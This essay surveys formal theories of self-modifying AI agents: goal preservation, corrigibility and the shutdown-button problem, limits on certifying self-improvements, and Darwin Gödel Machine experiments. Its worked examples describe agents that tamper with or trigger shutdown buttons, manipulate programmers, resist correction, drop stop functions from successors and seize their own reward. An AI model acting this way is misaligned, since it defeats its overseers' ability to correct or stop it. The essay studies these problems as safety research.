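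### What counts as a procedure

Twelve years before Shannon's theory, Alan Turing had made the idea of a procedure precise. He wanted to settle David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, which asks for a general process that determines whether any given formula of logic is provable. Anyone who found such a process could present it, but proving that none exists requires knowing what counts as a process. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing found an answer by considering what a person does when calculating on paper.

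The person has a limited memory and can take in only a few symbols at once. We recognise theorem 157 at a glance, but we have to compare the figures one by one to tell theorem 157767733443477 from another with a similar number. Turing's machine therefore has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, and it scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square determine what it does next. It can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state. One of Turing's examples writes 0 and 1 alternately and needs four states. In the first it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first.

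Turing also gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on "states of mind". Suppose the person stops after every step, leaves a note on how to continue, and forgets the work. The note and the symbols on the paper must contain everything needed for the next step, and a machine can write down the same sequence of notes and symbols.

Turing used this definition to prove that no machine can determine, for every formula, whether it is provable. The logician Alonzo Church had recently reached a similar conclusion from a very different definition, and Turing outlined a proof that the two definitions are equivalent. Turing's definition meets Carnap's similarity criterion better than Shannon's does, because it stays close to what people do when they follow rules. But it puts no limit on time or tape length, so a procedure that would take longer than the age of the universe still counts as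 a computation.

### Perfect chess on paper

A perfect chess player is easy to describe if we ignore time, and Shannon (1950) did so in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. The machine lists every legal move, every reply, every reply to that, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game ends because fifty moves without a capture or pawn move count as a draw. The machine labels each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won, and then works backwards. A position with White to move gets the highest value among the positions one move away, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest. The machine then picks a move that leads to the best value for its side.

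No computer could carry this out. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position, so that a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10¹²⁰. At one line of play per microsecond, he wrote, the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. (His own figures imply about 10¹⁰⁶.)

More than a century earlier, Poe had argued that a machine could not play chess, after seeing a supposed automaton called the Turk. His essay, *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, appeared in the *Southern Literary Messenger* in April 1836 and is reprinted in Pollin (1997), *April 1836 (Texts)*. He contrasted the fixed steps of Charles Babbage's calculating machine with the open choices of a chess game, and thought he could demonstrate *a priori* that a mind controlled the Turk. He was right that a person was hiding inside it, but his general argument fails. A machine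 can play chess without knowing which move its opponent will make, because the tree of moves and replies gives it an answer to each possible move.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares draw on this contrast to recommend unbounded analysis, which means solving a problem for an unlimited computer first, to find out what a solution would be. Any program that runs on an ordinary computer also runs on a larger one. So if nobody can write a program for some task even assuming unlimited computing power, we must be confused about what the task involves.

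Soares set out the argument in *MIRI's Approach*, a statement that MIRI published in 2015. He imagined a computer the size of Jupiter and a box that shows it pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. We know in principle how to write a program that would do well. It treats every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discards those that conflict with what it has seen, and gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain. It then gives the answers with the highest predicted score. (The box has to be indestructible, because otherwise the best plan would probably be to break it open and change the score.)

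Now suppose the task is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The program receives no score, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own hypotheses and check how they are bonded. If it later learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, it must find the diamonds again in its new model. Soares knew of no way to write such a program for a computer of any size.

It is easy to write something that only appears to pass this test. For example, no computer can run the chess instruction "choose the move with the greatest goodness G" until someone specifies how to calculate G. Shannon's rule for working backwards from the end of the game specifies how to calculate it.

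The argument seems sound, but it applies to programs that someone has to write and understand. When critics challenged it on a forum copy of the MIRI post, Soares asked one of them whether a future programmer, asked how an AI models the world, would explain the algorithm or just say that it was a big neural net that had trained for a long time. The second answer is fairly accurate for today's large language models. They show that people can build a system that works without first clearing up their confusion about how it works. This doesn't refute Soares, who already counted conversation among the tasks we could solve by brute force, given a way to score the results.

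### Precedents chosen from the successes

Soares also appealed to history. Turing and Church developed a theory of computation before there were electronic computers, Andrey Kolmogorov formalised probability, and Shannon and his contemporaries formalised chess. These are all successes, and we would expect to find a few whether most attempts to formalise vague questions succeed or only one in a hundred does. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need a list of failures, which Soares did not give.

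Even the successes involved much wasted effort. Soares noted that philosophers and mathematicians trying to formalise uncertainty ran into paradoxes for hundreds of years before Kolmogorov. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged that most papers published on the subject through 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work.

AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, is a good candidate for a formalism that is exact but has led to little. It extends the procedure for the box to every environment that a program could produce and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, but no computer can run it. One critic on the forum pointed out that papers on AIXI had only about 100 citations and that it had come up once on a large machine-learning forum.

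Soares had a higher opinion of the theory. He reported that the founders of the AI company DeepMind had named a thesis by Shane Legg, who worked on the same theory, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. This is evidence that the theory encouraged people, but Soares agreed that DeepMind was not trying to implement AIXI. The formalism has been more useful to critics, because it is exact enough for them to show that such an agent would try to seize control of its own reward. The theory has been only modestly fruitful by Carnap's standard.

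Soares offered another precedent in the same discussion. In the 1970s, programmers built "expert systems" from many improvised rules, and he argued that a formal theory of probabilistic reasoning later replaced a whole class of them. The critic replied that this had happened in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that in most others the improvised systems had survived until neural networks began to replace them.

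The selection objection still allows a weaker claim, that people have sometimes defined a concept well before they could build anything that used it. The successes also had some way to be checked. Turing had an open problem to settle. Shannon's information theory wasn't ahead of its technology. Telegraph operators were already sending E, the most common letter, as a single dot, and engineers could compare his theorems with working equipment. A chess program can be judged by whether it wins, but a theorem about whether an ideal agent would keep its goals has no comparable test as long as no real program resembles that agent.

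### When unlimited power misleads

The other objection is that a solution for an unlimited machine can mislead us about limited ones. Poe made this kind of mistake when he took the Turk's occasional losses as further evidence of a human operator, because a pure machine "would always win". Shannon called the inference a non sequitur. Poe was nearly right about a machine that searches the whole game tree, since it would never lose from a winning position, but he was wrong to expect any real machine to play that way.

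Shannon illustrated the difference with two players of unlimited intellect, who look at the pieces before either one resigns or they agree to a draw. For them, every position is a win, a loss or a draw, and the smallest winning advantage is as good as checkmate on the next move. For a real player, winning is easier with an extra queen than with an extra pawn. Shannon's practical program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches on a graded scale, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus adjustments for mobility and weak pawns. The program keeps the ideal player's rule for working backwards but adds the scoring formula, and most of Shannon's paper is about this practical kind of play. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

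The same question came up in the forum discussion, where the critic who had dismissed AIXI suggested that unlimited computing power might make some problems harder. Soares answered that one can always leave the extra power unused. Another commenter replied that the assumption might still misdirect researchers' attention. AIXI can describe the whole world at the most basic level, so what happens to "diamond" when that level changes looks like a deep puzzle. A limited agent has to keep several models and switch between them, using the detailed ones only when the precision is worth the extra computation. Its designers need to make sure that "diamond" refers to the same things in all of them. This changes what would count as a solution, but the difficulty remains, because the agent must still recognise diamond in a model that describes only particles.

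In questions about self-modification, assuming unlimited computing power can remove the problem altogether. An agent that could simulate its successor exactly would know everything the successor was going to do and would never have to trust it. But the agent would have to be larger than its successor, and the interesting case is an agent that builds something at least as capable as itself. A useful model therefore has to limit some of the agent's abilities and not others. For example, it might let the agent search for proofs without limit but not predict its successor's particular actions.

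## Will an agent that can rewrite its goals keep them?

The usual informal argument that an agent would keep its goals is a thought experiment about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered, a pill that would make him want to kill. If he knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he expects that he would murder people after taking it, and he now regards that as bad. The page *preference stability* on the forum LessWrong applies the same reasoning to a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. The argument covers only what an agent wants, and the agent might have separate reasons to change the rule by which it chooses.

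This only works if Gandhi understands what the pill does. A less capable agent might want to become smarter while keeping its goal, but not know which changes to its code would do that. It also only works if nobody else rewards or punishes him for his choice. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, describes some exceptions. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather have its goals partly changed than be destroyed.

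To examine how general such tendencies are, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable* that Gallow found a bias towards preserving one's desires, though no guarantee, and no such bias towards staying alive. Keeping a goal and resisting shutdown are therefore different tendencies, although writers often treat them together.

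### The pill under three value functions

Everitt and colleagues give a formula for each of the three ways of valuing the future that the chess program illustrated. Let a be an action, h the history so far, e the next percept, u the present utility function and u′ the one that a installs. Let π be the plan under evaluation and π′ the policy that a installs. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes a utility n steps away count γⁿ times as much as one now. The three values of an action are then:

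Hedonistic: E[u′(hae) + γV(π, hae)]
Ignorant: E[u(hae) + γV(π, hae)]
Realistic: E[u(hae) + γV(π′, hae)]

E is the expected value, and V is the value of continuing from the new history. The hedonistic agent calculates V using its later utility functions, while the other two agents use u.

Suppose Gandhi gets a utility of 1 for each day on which nobody in his city is murdered and 0 for every other day. The pill would reverse these numbers. As he is, he keeps the peace on 80% of days. If he wanted murders, there would be one on 90% of days. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 every day for ever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Counting from the day after his decision:

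Refuse the pill (all three): 0.8 × 10 = 8
Take it (hedonistic): 0.9 × 10 = 9
Take it (ignorant): 0.8 × 10 = 8
Take it (realistic): 0.1 × 10 = 1

The hedonistic Gandhi takes the pill because his later self would get what it wanted slightly more often. If the police were better and he could expect a murder on only half of all days, the pill would be worth 5 and he would refuse it. He prefers whichever goal is easiest to satisfy, so the best pill would make him content with anything. Everitt and colleagues proved in general that no policy has a higher value for a hedonistic agent than one that replaces its utility function with the constant 1 at every step. That policy achieves the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ), and leaves the agent free to do anything in the world. In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to keep receiving its constant 1, and it may be hard to stop.

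The ignorant Gandhi is indifferent to the pill because he predicts that he will remain peaceful whether or not he takes it. For an ignorant agent, two plans that differ only in a modification always have the same value. The proof of this theorem assumes that percepts, utilities and later policies don't depend on the record of past modifications, so the agent predicts the same future either way. An ignorant agent doesn't aim to damage itself, but it may do so by accident. Everitt and colleagues think designers who assume that an agent's actions can affect only the outside world will typically build an ignorant agent.

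The realistic Gandhi refuses to have his goals changed. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because the realistic value function is their measure of performance. Their theorem about the policies such an agent later installs covers only histories that result from the agent's own choices, so a new policy may be terrible in situations the agent should never reach. The theorem also doesn't rule out a chess program altering the server to report wins, because this changes the program's percepts without changing its utility function.

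Even when the theorem applies, the agent may not behave as its designers wanted. Some designers intend an agent's utility function to improve as the agent learns what people value. A realistic agent would rather stop this learning, because its later utility function would rate things differently from its present one. It may also remove a built-in habit of trying unfamiliar actions if those actions lower its expected utility.

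The theorem doesn't cover the bargains Omohundro described, because it assumes that percepts don't depend on modifications, and a marketer pays the system because it has changed its goal. Suppose Gandhi's captors offer him a milder pill, after which he would keep the peace on half of all days, and say they will kill him if he refuses. If he died, 30% of days would be peaceful. Taking the pill is then worth 5 and refusing is worth 3, so even the realistic Gandhi takes it.

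Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had used a similar model in 2011, with programs in place of named policies and a value function equivalent to the realistic one. In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), they let an agent modelled on AIXI alter its own inputs and let the environment read and write the agent's code. Everitt and colleagues left out the environment's access to the code, so in their model only the agent can change its goals.

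### Small mistakes that grow

All of this assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model and the realistic way of valuing the future, but allows four kinds of imperfection. An "ε-optimizer" makes choices whose value is up to ε below the best available. A "misaligned" agent's utility function is off by up to ε at each step. An "ignorant" agent's probabilities for the next percept are off by up to ε (Everitt and colleagues use "ignorant" differently). An "impatient" agent discounts the future too heavily.

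| Type of agent | Bound on the value it loses | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer, at step t | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 by step 67 |
| Misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Impatient | about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*) | about 87 out of 100, if the correct factor is γ* = 0.99 |

In the last row, k is the number of steps it takes the agent's own discounting to halve a utility, which is about 6.6 here. The impatient agent can lose most of the utility it could have had, but its loss does not grow with time, and neither do the losses of the misaligned and ignorant agents. Each agent optimizes perfectly for a slightly wrong utility function, set of beliefs or discount rate, so it never switches to a policy that it rates as worse.

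The ε-optimizer's loss can grow exponentially until no value is left. If the agent's policy at step t loses an amount δ from then on, that loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The agent tolerates errors of up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. For example, a pill that has no effect for 63 days and then makes Gandhi want to kill would eventually reduce the value of his future from 8 to 1. When he decides whether to take it, the discounted loss is only 0.9⁶³ × 7, or about 0.009, so a Gandhi who makes errors of up to 0.01 might take it.

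Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes close to this bound. It acts perfectly for a fixed number of steps, installing a new policy at each one, and then acts as badly as possible forever. Their contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves holds only if those agents stay within ε of the best choice in every situation they reach, which is how Tětek and colleagues informally describe an ε-optimizer. Otherwise, a single fixed policy could also act well for 66 steps and badly afterwards. An agent that replaces its policy may be within ε only at the start, because the new policy is not guaranteed to choose as well.

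With ε = 0, the bound gives back the theorem about realistic agents. (Tětek and colleagues add that the theorem holds only with probability one and not for every sequence of percepts. But there is no difference if every percept always has a positive probability, which both papers assume.)

This is a worst-case result and does not show that a typical imperfect agent would decline in this way. It also matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does, since by the agent's own discounted standard it never loses more than ε. Designers who introduced discounting just to make planning manageable could easily be in that position. An agent could require a proof that each change is an improvement, as a design called the Gödel machine does, but it would then have to pass up any improvement it could not prove.

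### Letting other people change the goal

If realistic agents protect their goals, they also protect mistaken ones. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build an agent that lets its programmers correct it. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves these properties in any agent it creates.

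They doubted that penalties for deception would be enough. An agent that still wanted to mislead its programmers would look for ways of influencing them that its definition of deception failed to cover. They preferred to remove the incentive, and studied a simple case in which the programmers have a shutdown button. The agent acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that would:

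- make the agent shut down if someone presses the button;
- give it no incentive to prevent the press;
- give it no incentive to cause the press;
- lead it to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise make it pursue its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to use the normal utility function if nobody presses the button, and give a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance of a press. The agent can tamper with the button, which lowers the chance to 10% but reduces the value of normal operation to 9. If shutting down is worth 4:

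Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
Tamper with it: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5

If shutting down is worth 16, the agent has the opposite incentive. Suppose it can alarm the programmers, for the same loss of utility, and raise the chance of a press to 90%. Alarming them is worth 15.3, while leaving the button alone is worth 13. With these figures, the agent behaves well only if the reward for shutting down is between 7.75 and 10.25, and the range narrows towards 10 as the loss from manipulation shrinks. No fixed reward will stay in the range for long, because the value of normal operation changes. An agent that won the lottery, for example, would have more to lose from being turned off.

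### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a reward that adjusts itself. He imagined someone watching an AI with a finger on a detonator. If the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to seize the detonator, and nobody would have to work out what it valued. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their button, writing N for the normal utility function and S for the one that rewards shutting down:

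If nobody presses the button: U = N
If somebody does: U = S + E[N | no press] − E[S | press]

The added terms give the agent the value it would have expected without a press and subtract the value it expects from shutting down. These expectations depend on the agent's first action but not its second, so once somebody presses the button, the agent maximizes S by shutting down. Before that, the expected value of any action is E[N | no press]. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, and will not give up any of that value to change the chance of a press.

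For the same reason, the agent will not give up any utility to make its successors obey the button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. A version with no stop function is worth 10 in normal operation, but −1,000 according to S if somebody presses the button and the machines keep running. A version with a stop function is worth 9.99 in normal operation and 0 if somebody presses the button. The agent chooses the version with no stop function, because the added terms fully offset the loss of 1,000. It would treat its own shutdown routine the same way when rewriting its code. Armstrong had thought that an indifferent AI would normally replace its utility function with another indifferent one, but he warned that this was not automatic.

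The agent also has a reason to press the button itself when things go badly. Suppose N gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press] is 10, and the agent receives 10 after tails too. Armstrong had recommended tying indifference to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent cannot change, but the agent can affect when people press a button.

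Soares and colleagues thought that the coin problem might be solved with a different kind of conditional, in which the agent considers what would have happened if the button had not been pressed, rather than what it could infer from the button not being pressed. They were less hopeful about successors. An agent that acts exactly like a maximiser of N until somebody presses the button can't also spend resources on keeping the button working. Telling it to preserve the button whatever resources that took would not help, since it might then check and recheck the button for ever.

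### Agents that don't compare long and short lives

Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. Thornley, who had disputed the coherence theorems, reached a similar view by proving how hard the problem is for agents with ordinary preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind one of his 2024 results, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the last choice. Such an agent chooses the option whose prospects it prefers overall, so it will try to prevent shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on, and try to cause shutdown if it thinks the opposite.

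Thornley also proved that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the button. Designers therefore face a trade-off, because in the model of Tětek and colleagues a less patient ε-optimizer can deteriorate faster.

Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences only between outcomes with the same shutdown time. The agent has a preferential gap between early and late shutdown. He adds conditions under which it ignores the probabilities of different shutdown times and considers only how well it does given each of them. Suppose it would produce 4 units of work if shut down early and 10 if shut down late, and that tampering with the shutdown button reduces output by one unit in either case. An agent that maximised expected output might tamper to make late shutdown more likely. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone because tampering would leave it with 3 units instead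 of 4 if shut down early, and 9 instead of 10 if shut down late.

This removes the incentives to prevent or cause a button press without compensating the agent. It does less to ensure that successors respond to the button, since an agent that ignores the probability of early shutdown has no obvious reason to use resources to keep early shutdown possible. The proposal also requires the gaps to survive self-modification, and Petersen's results about incomplete preferences give some reason to think they could.

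Other papers start from different goals. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the agent's objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, so it has reason to follow an instruction to shut down, which it treats as information about what that person wants. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) drops the condition that the agent must not want the button pressed and makes shutdown its final goal. If such an agent worked out how to escape human control, it would turn itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that an agent unable to reach its own button might behave dangerously to make people press it. The paper acknowledges this problem but considers it less serious than they did.

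Clark argues that for almost any goal an agent regards as settled, people's power to override the agent is a disadvantage, so it has a reason to weaken that power even if it wishes people well. He accepts that this argument assumes complete preferences and so does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences of the kind Thornley describes. He also excepts agents that are uncertain about their own objectives, which may prefer to defer to people under suitable conditions. Soares and colleagues were more doubtful that uncertainty would make an agent defer. They imagined an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what that involves. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist programmers who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

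## Can a test accept every real improvement and nothing else?

An agent that keeps its goal still has to work out which changes to its code would serve that goal. Ideally, before making each change, it would run a test that accepted every real improvement and rejected everything else. The chess program in the first example had no such test, so it relied on an estimate of how likely its patch was to work.

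### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed proof as the test. His machine's software has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the utility function, the machine's initial software, and whatever its designers know about the environment. (The software can contain a description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print itself.) The searcher tries many small programs that generate proofs, each of which may also write a proposed replacement for the machine's software.

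Before it switches to a replacement, the machine must prove that switching at a stated moment has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. The replacement can then overwrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current software, it goes on searching, so the comparison already takes later discoveries into account. A patch might raise the chess program's win rate from 60% to 64% but also delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would soon have found a patch worth 70%, then keeping the current software is worth almost 70%, and the theorem the machine needs is false. Schmidhuber calls every switch "globally optimal", by which he means that making it now is worth more than waiting for any alternative the searcher might produce later, not that the new program is the best one possible.

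Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. This assumption seems too weak, because a consistent theory can still prove false sentences. The axioms have to be true of the machine and its surroundings, which is a demanding requirement outside a simulation.

Schmidhuber acknowledged that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the machine must ignore some helpful changes that it can't prove are helpful. In certain contrived environments, it can never prove that any change is worthwhile. With limited time and memory, it also misses improvements whose proofs are too long. He argued that this shouldn't worry us because people can't do much about an improvement without a proof either, but people often adopt unproven improvements on the evidence of trials. His better reply is that the machine doesn't need exact utilities. It may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's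 speed is worth the short time needed to install the change, regardless of what the subroutine later achieves.

### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

Perhaps a cleverer test would miss nothing. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no automatic test can do this in general. They treat agents as programs and use four definitions:

- A score J gives each program a value that depends only on what the program does. Nobody need be able to compute it.
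- A certifier V is a program that takes the current agent p and a proposed replacement q, always halts, and outputs 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it.
- V is sound if it accepts q only when J(q) > J(p).
- V is complete if it accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

Their main theorem uses a simple score J(p), which is 1 if p halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. No certifier is both sound and complete for this score.

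To prove it, take any certifier V and let p be a program that just outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a program q that obtains its own code. It runs V on p and q, and then does the opposite of what V's answer would call for:

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0, so J(q) = 0 and V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1, so J(q) = 1 and V is not complete.

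V always halts, so q does too. The same trick works for any score that depends only on behaviour and ranks at least one program above another. In chess, q could play like a champion if V rejects it and resign on the first move if V accepts it.

Much of this was already known. The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others don't. For a fixed p, "scores higher than p" is such a property. Moser and colleagues therefore describe their theorem about certifiers as close to a restatement of Rice's. They say their proof adds an explicit program that defeats the test, although some textbook proofs of Rice's theorem construct one in the same way. Their results about searching for improvements, and about what limited tests can do, go further beyond Rice's theorem.

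If V is sound, it must reject the program q, so q outputs 1 and is an improvement. Anyone who assumes that V is sound can prove this in two lines, yet V can't accept q. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) used a similar observation to prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and it has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Their example is a program that calls the system to check whether the program itself always halts, and runs forever if the answer is yes. An accurate system can't answer yes, so the program halts, and people who trust the system can prove that it does. Their proof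 relies on the assumption that the system is accurate, which limits what the theorem shows about human ability. People would be in the same position as the system if a program consulted them, and the paper does not claim that human reasoning is beyond machines in general.

### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the test

An agent needs only one good change at a time, so it doesn't have to judge every possible change. Moser and colleagues therefore considered a searcher, which receives the current agent p and the code of a program that lists proposals. It must return an improvement from the list if there is one, and must never return anything else. They proved that this is impossible too. The searcher fails on a list that starts with a program q and then repeats p forever. The program q runs the searcher on this same list and outputs 0 if the searcher returned q, and 1 otherwise. The searcher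 therefore either returns q when q is no better than p, or misses the only improvement on the list.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a certifier tosses coins, always halts, and for every pair of programs gives the wrong answer with probability at most a third. A deterministic program could try every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the probability that the certifier accepts, and accept if that probability is at least a half. That program would be a sound and complete certifier, which the first theorem rules out.

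Designers could instead keep the certifier's code secret. This may stop a particular agent from building q, but q still exists, and an agent that sees enough of the certifier's decisions may learn to predict it. The theorems do not apply to a test that consults a person, but this gives no reason to think the person would judge better.

A certifier that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete, so either guarantee is easy to get alone. The Gödel machine gives up completeness but is more useful than a certifier that rejects everything. Moser and colleagues show that a sound test based on proofs must miss infinitely many improvements. A program can go through all possible proofs and list every pair that such a test would accept. If the test missed only finitely many improvements, we could complete the list by adding them. But no program can produce a complete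 list, because for some agents p, confirming that J(p) = 0 would mean watching p run forever.

This makes Schmidhuber's limitation precise, but only partly explains it. With this score, the test misses an improvement only when the current agent runs forever and no proof shows that it does. If p outputs 0, running any better program q proves that q is better. A real Gödel machine must prove harder statements, because its utility depends on everything it will do for the rest of its lifetime.

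### What a time limit restores

Real tests have a time limit. Let the measured score of a program be 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. If the number of proposals and the time taken to generate each one are also limited, a searcher can run them all and return the first with a higher measured score than p. If "improvement" means a higher measured score, the searcher returns only improvements and finds one whenever the proposals include one. The earlier trick fails because q would have to run the searcher, which runs several programs for up to T steps each, so q would exceed its own limit and score 0.

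However, the measured score can rise with every change while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues give an example that needs no self-reference and no attempt to cheat. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the true score counts every task the agent eventually gets right. The original agent solves them all, but always just after the time limit. Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong:

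| Update | Right in time | Right but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| First | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A test that is perfect for the measured score accepts all five updates. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally running a test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. How much the example matters depends on the agent's purpose. If its users also need answers within the limit, the measured score is the right one and the agent has improved.

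### When the evidence is a sample

A test is limited by its number of examples as well as by time, and an agent that keeps changing itself to do well on those examples may learn nothing that applies elsewhere. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when self-modification preserves the ability to learn. Their agent sees labelled examples and chooses a prediction rule from a set called its hypothesis class. The class is learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to find a rule nearly as good as the best in the class, whatever process generates the examples.

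By a classical theorem, a class of rules is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule cuts a line at one place and labels one side plus and the other minus. These rules can label two points in all four ways, but can't label three points plus, minus, plus, so their VC dimension is 2. Rules based on the sign of a polynomial of degree d have VC dimension d + 1.

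Because a self-modifying agent can change its hypothesis class, Wang, Dorchen and Jin combine all the classes that the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. They prove that learnability is preserved if and only if this combined class has a finite VC dimension. An agent that raises the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves the fit, with no upper limit, doesn't meet this condition. With 20 examples at different points, for instance, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Limiting each class separately isn't enough, because a class with a single hypothesis has VC dimension 0, but combining enough such classes can produce one that contains every possible hypothesis.

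They also give a test that meets the condition. It accepts a change only if the error on separate validation data falls by a large enough margin and the new class lies within a family of limited VC dimension that the designers fix in advance. Suppose that, with high probability, every measured error rate in the family is within 3 percentage points of the true one. To guarantee a real improvement of 1 point, the test must require a measured improvement of 7, since the old and new measurements could each be off by 3. If the initial error rate is 30% and the best possible is 10%, the agent can make at most 20 such changes.

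In Moser's terms, this test is sound with high probability but far from complete, since it would usually reject a change that really gained 2 points. The test also has to be protected from the agent, because an agent that can edit the test may have a reason to weaken it. A second test to protect the first would need protection too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin do not claim to solve this problem.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin support their claims with proofs and the polynomial example, and report no experiments. Their main theorem is the classical one applied to a new object, the combined class. It is a worst-case result. If the VC dimension is infinite, no guarantee can cover every possible source of examples, but an agent may still learn well from the examples it actually encounters. The researchers acknowledge that modern neural networks often do much better than such bounds predict.

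### Experiments in place of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests its changes on programming tasks instead of requiring proof that they help. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite the Python code but not the language model. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at the tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new version then attempts 10 tasks, and goes on to more if it does well enough.

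The archive accepts any new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Scores affect only which agents get to produce offspring. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, the best agent had two ancestors that did worse than their parents. A test that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected those two and ended the line that led to the best agent.

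On SWE-bench, the original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best of its descendants solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figures were 14.2% and 30.7%. Versions of the system without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the changes, did worse. The gains also carried over to another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. But the system modifies much less of itself than a Gödel machine could, since the agents can't alter the language model, the archive or the way the system selects parents.

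Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025; ICLR 2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that this holds only weakly. They compared the score that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to choose parents with the best result among each agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot.

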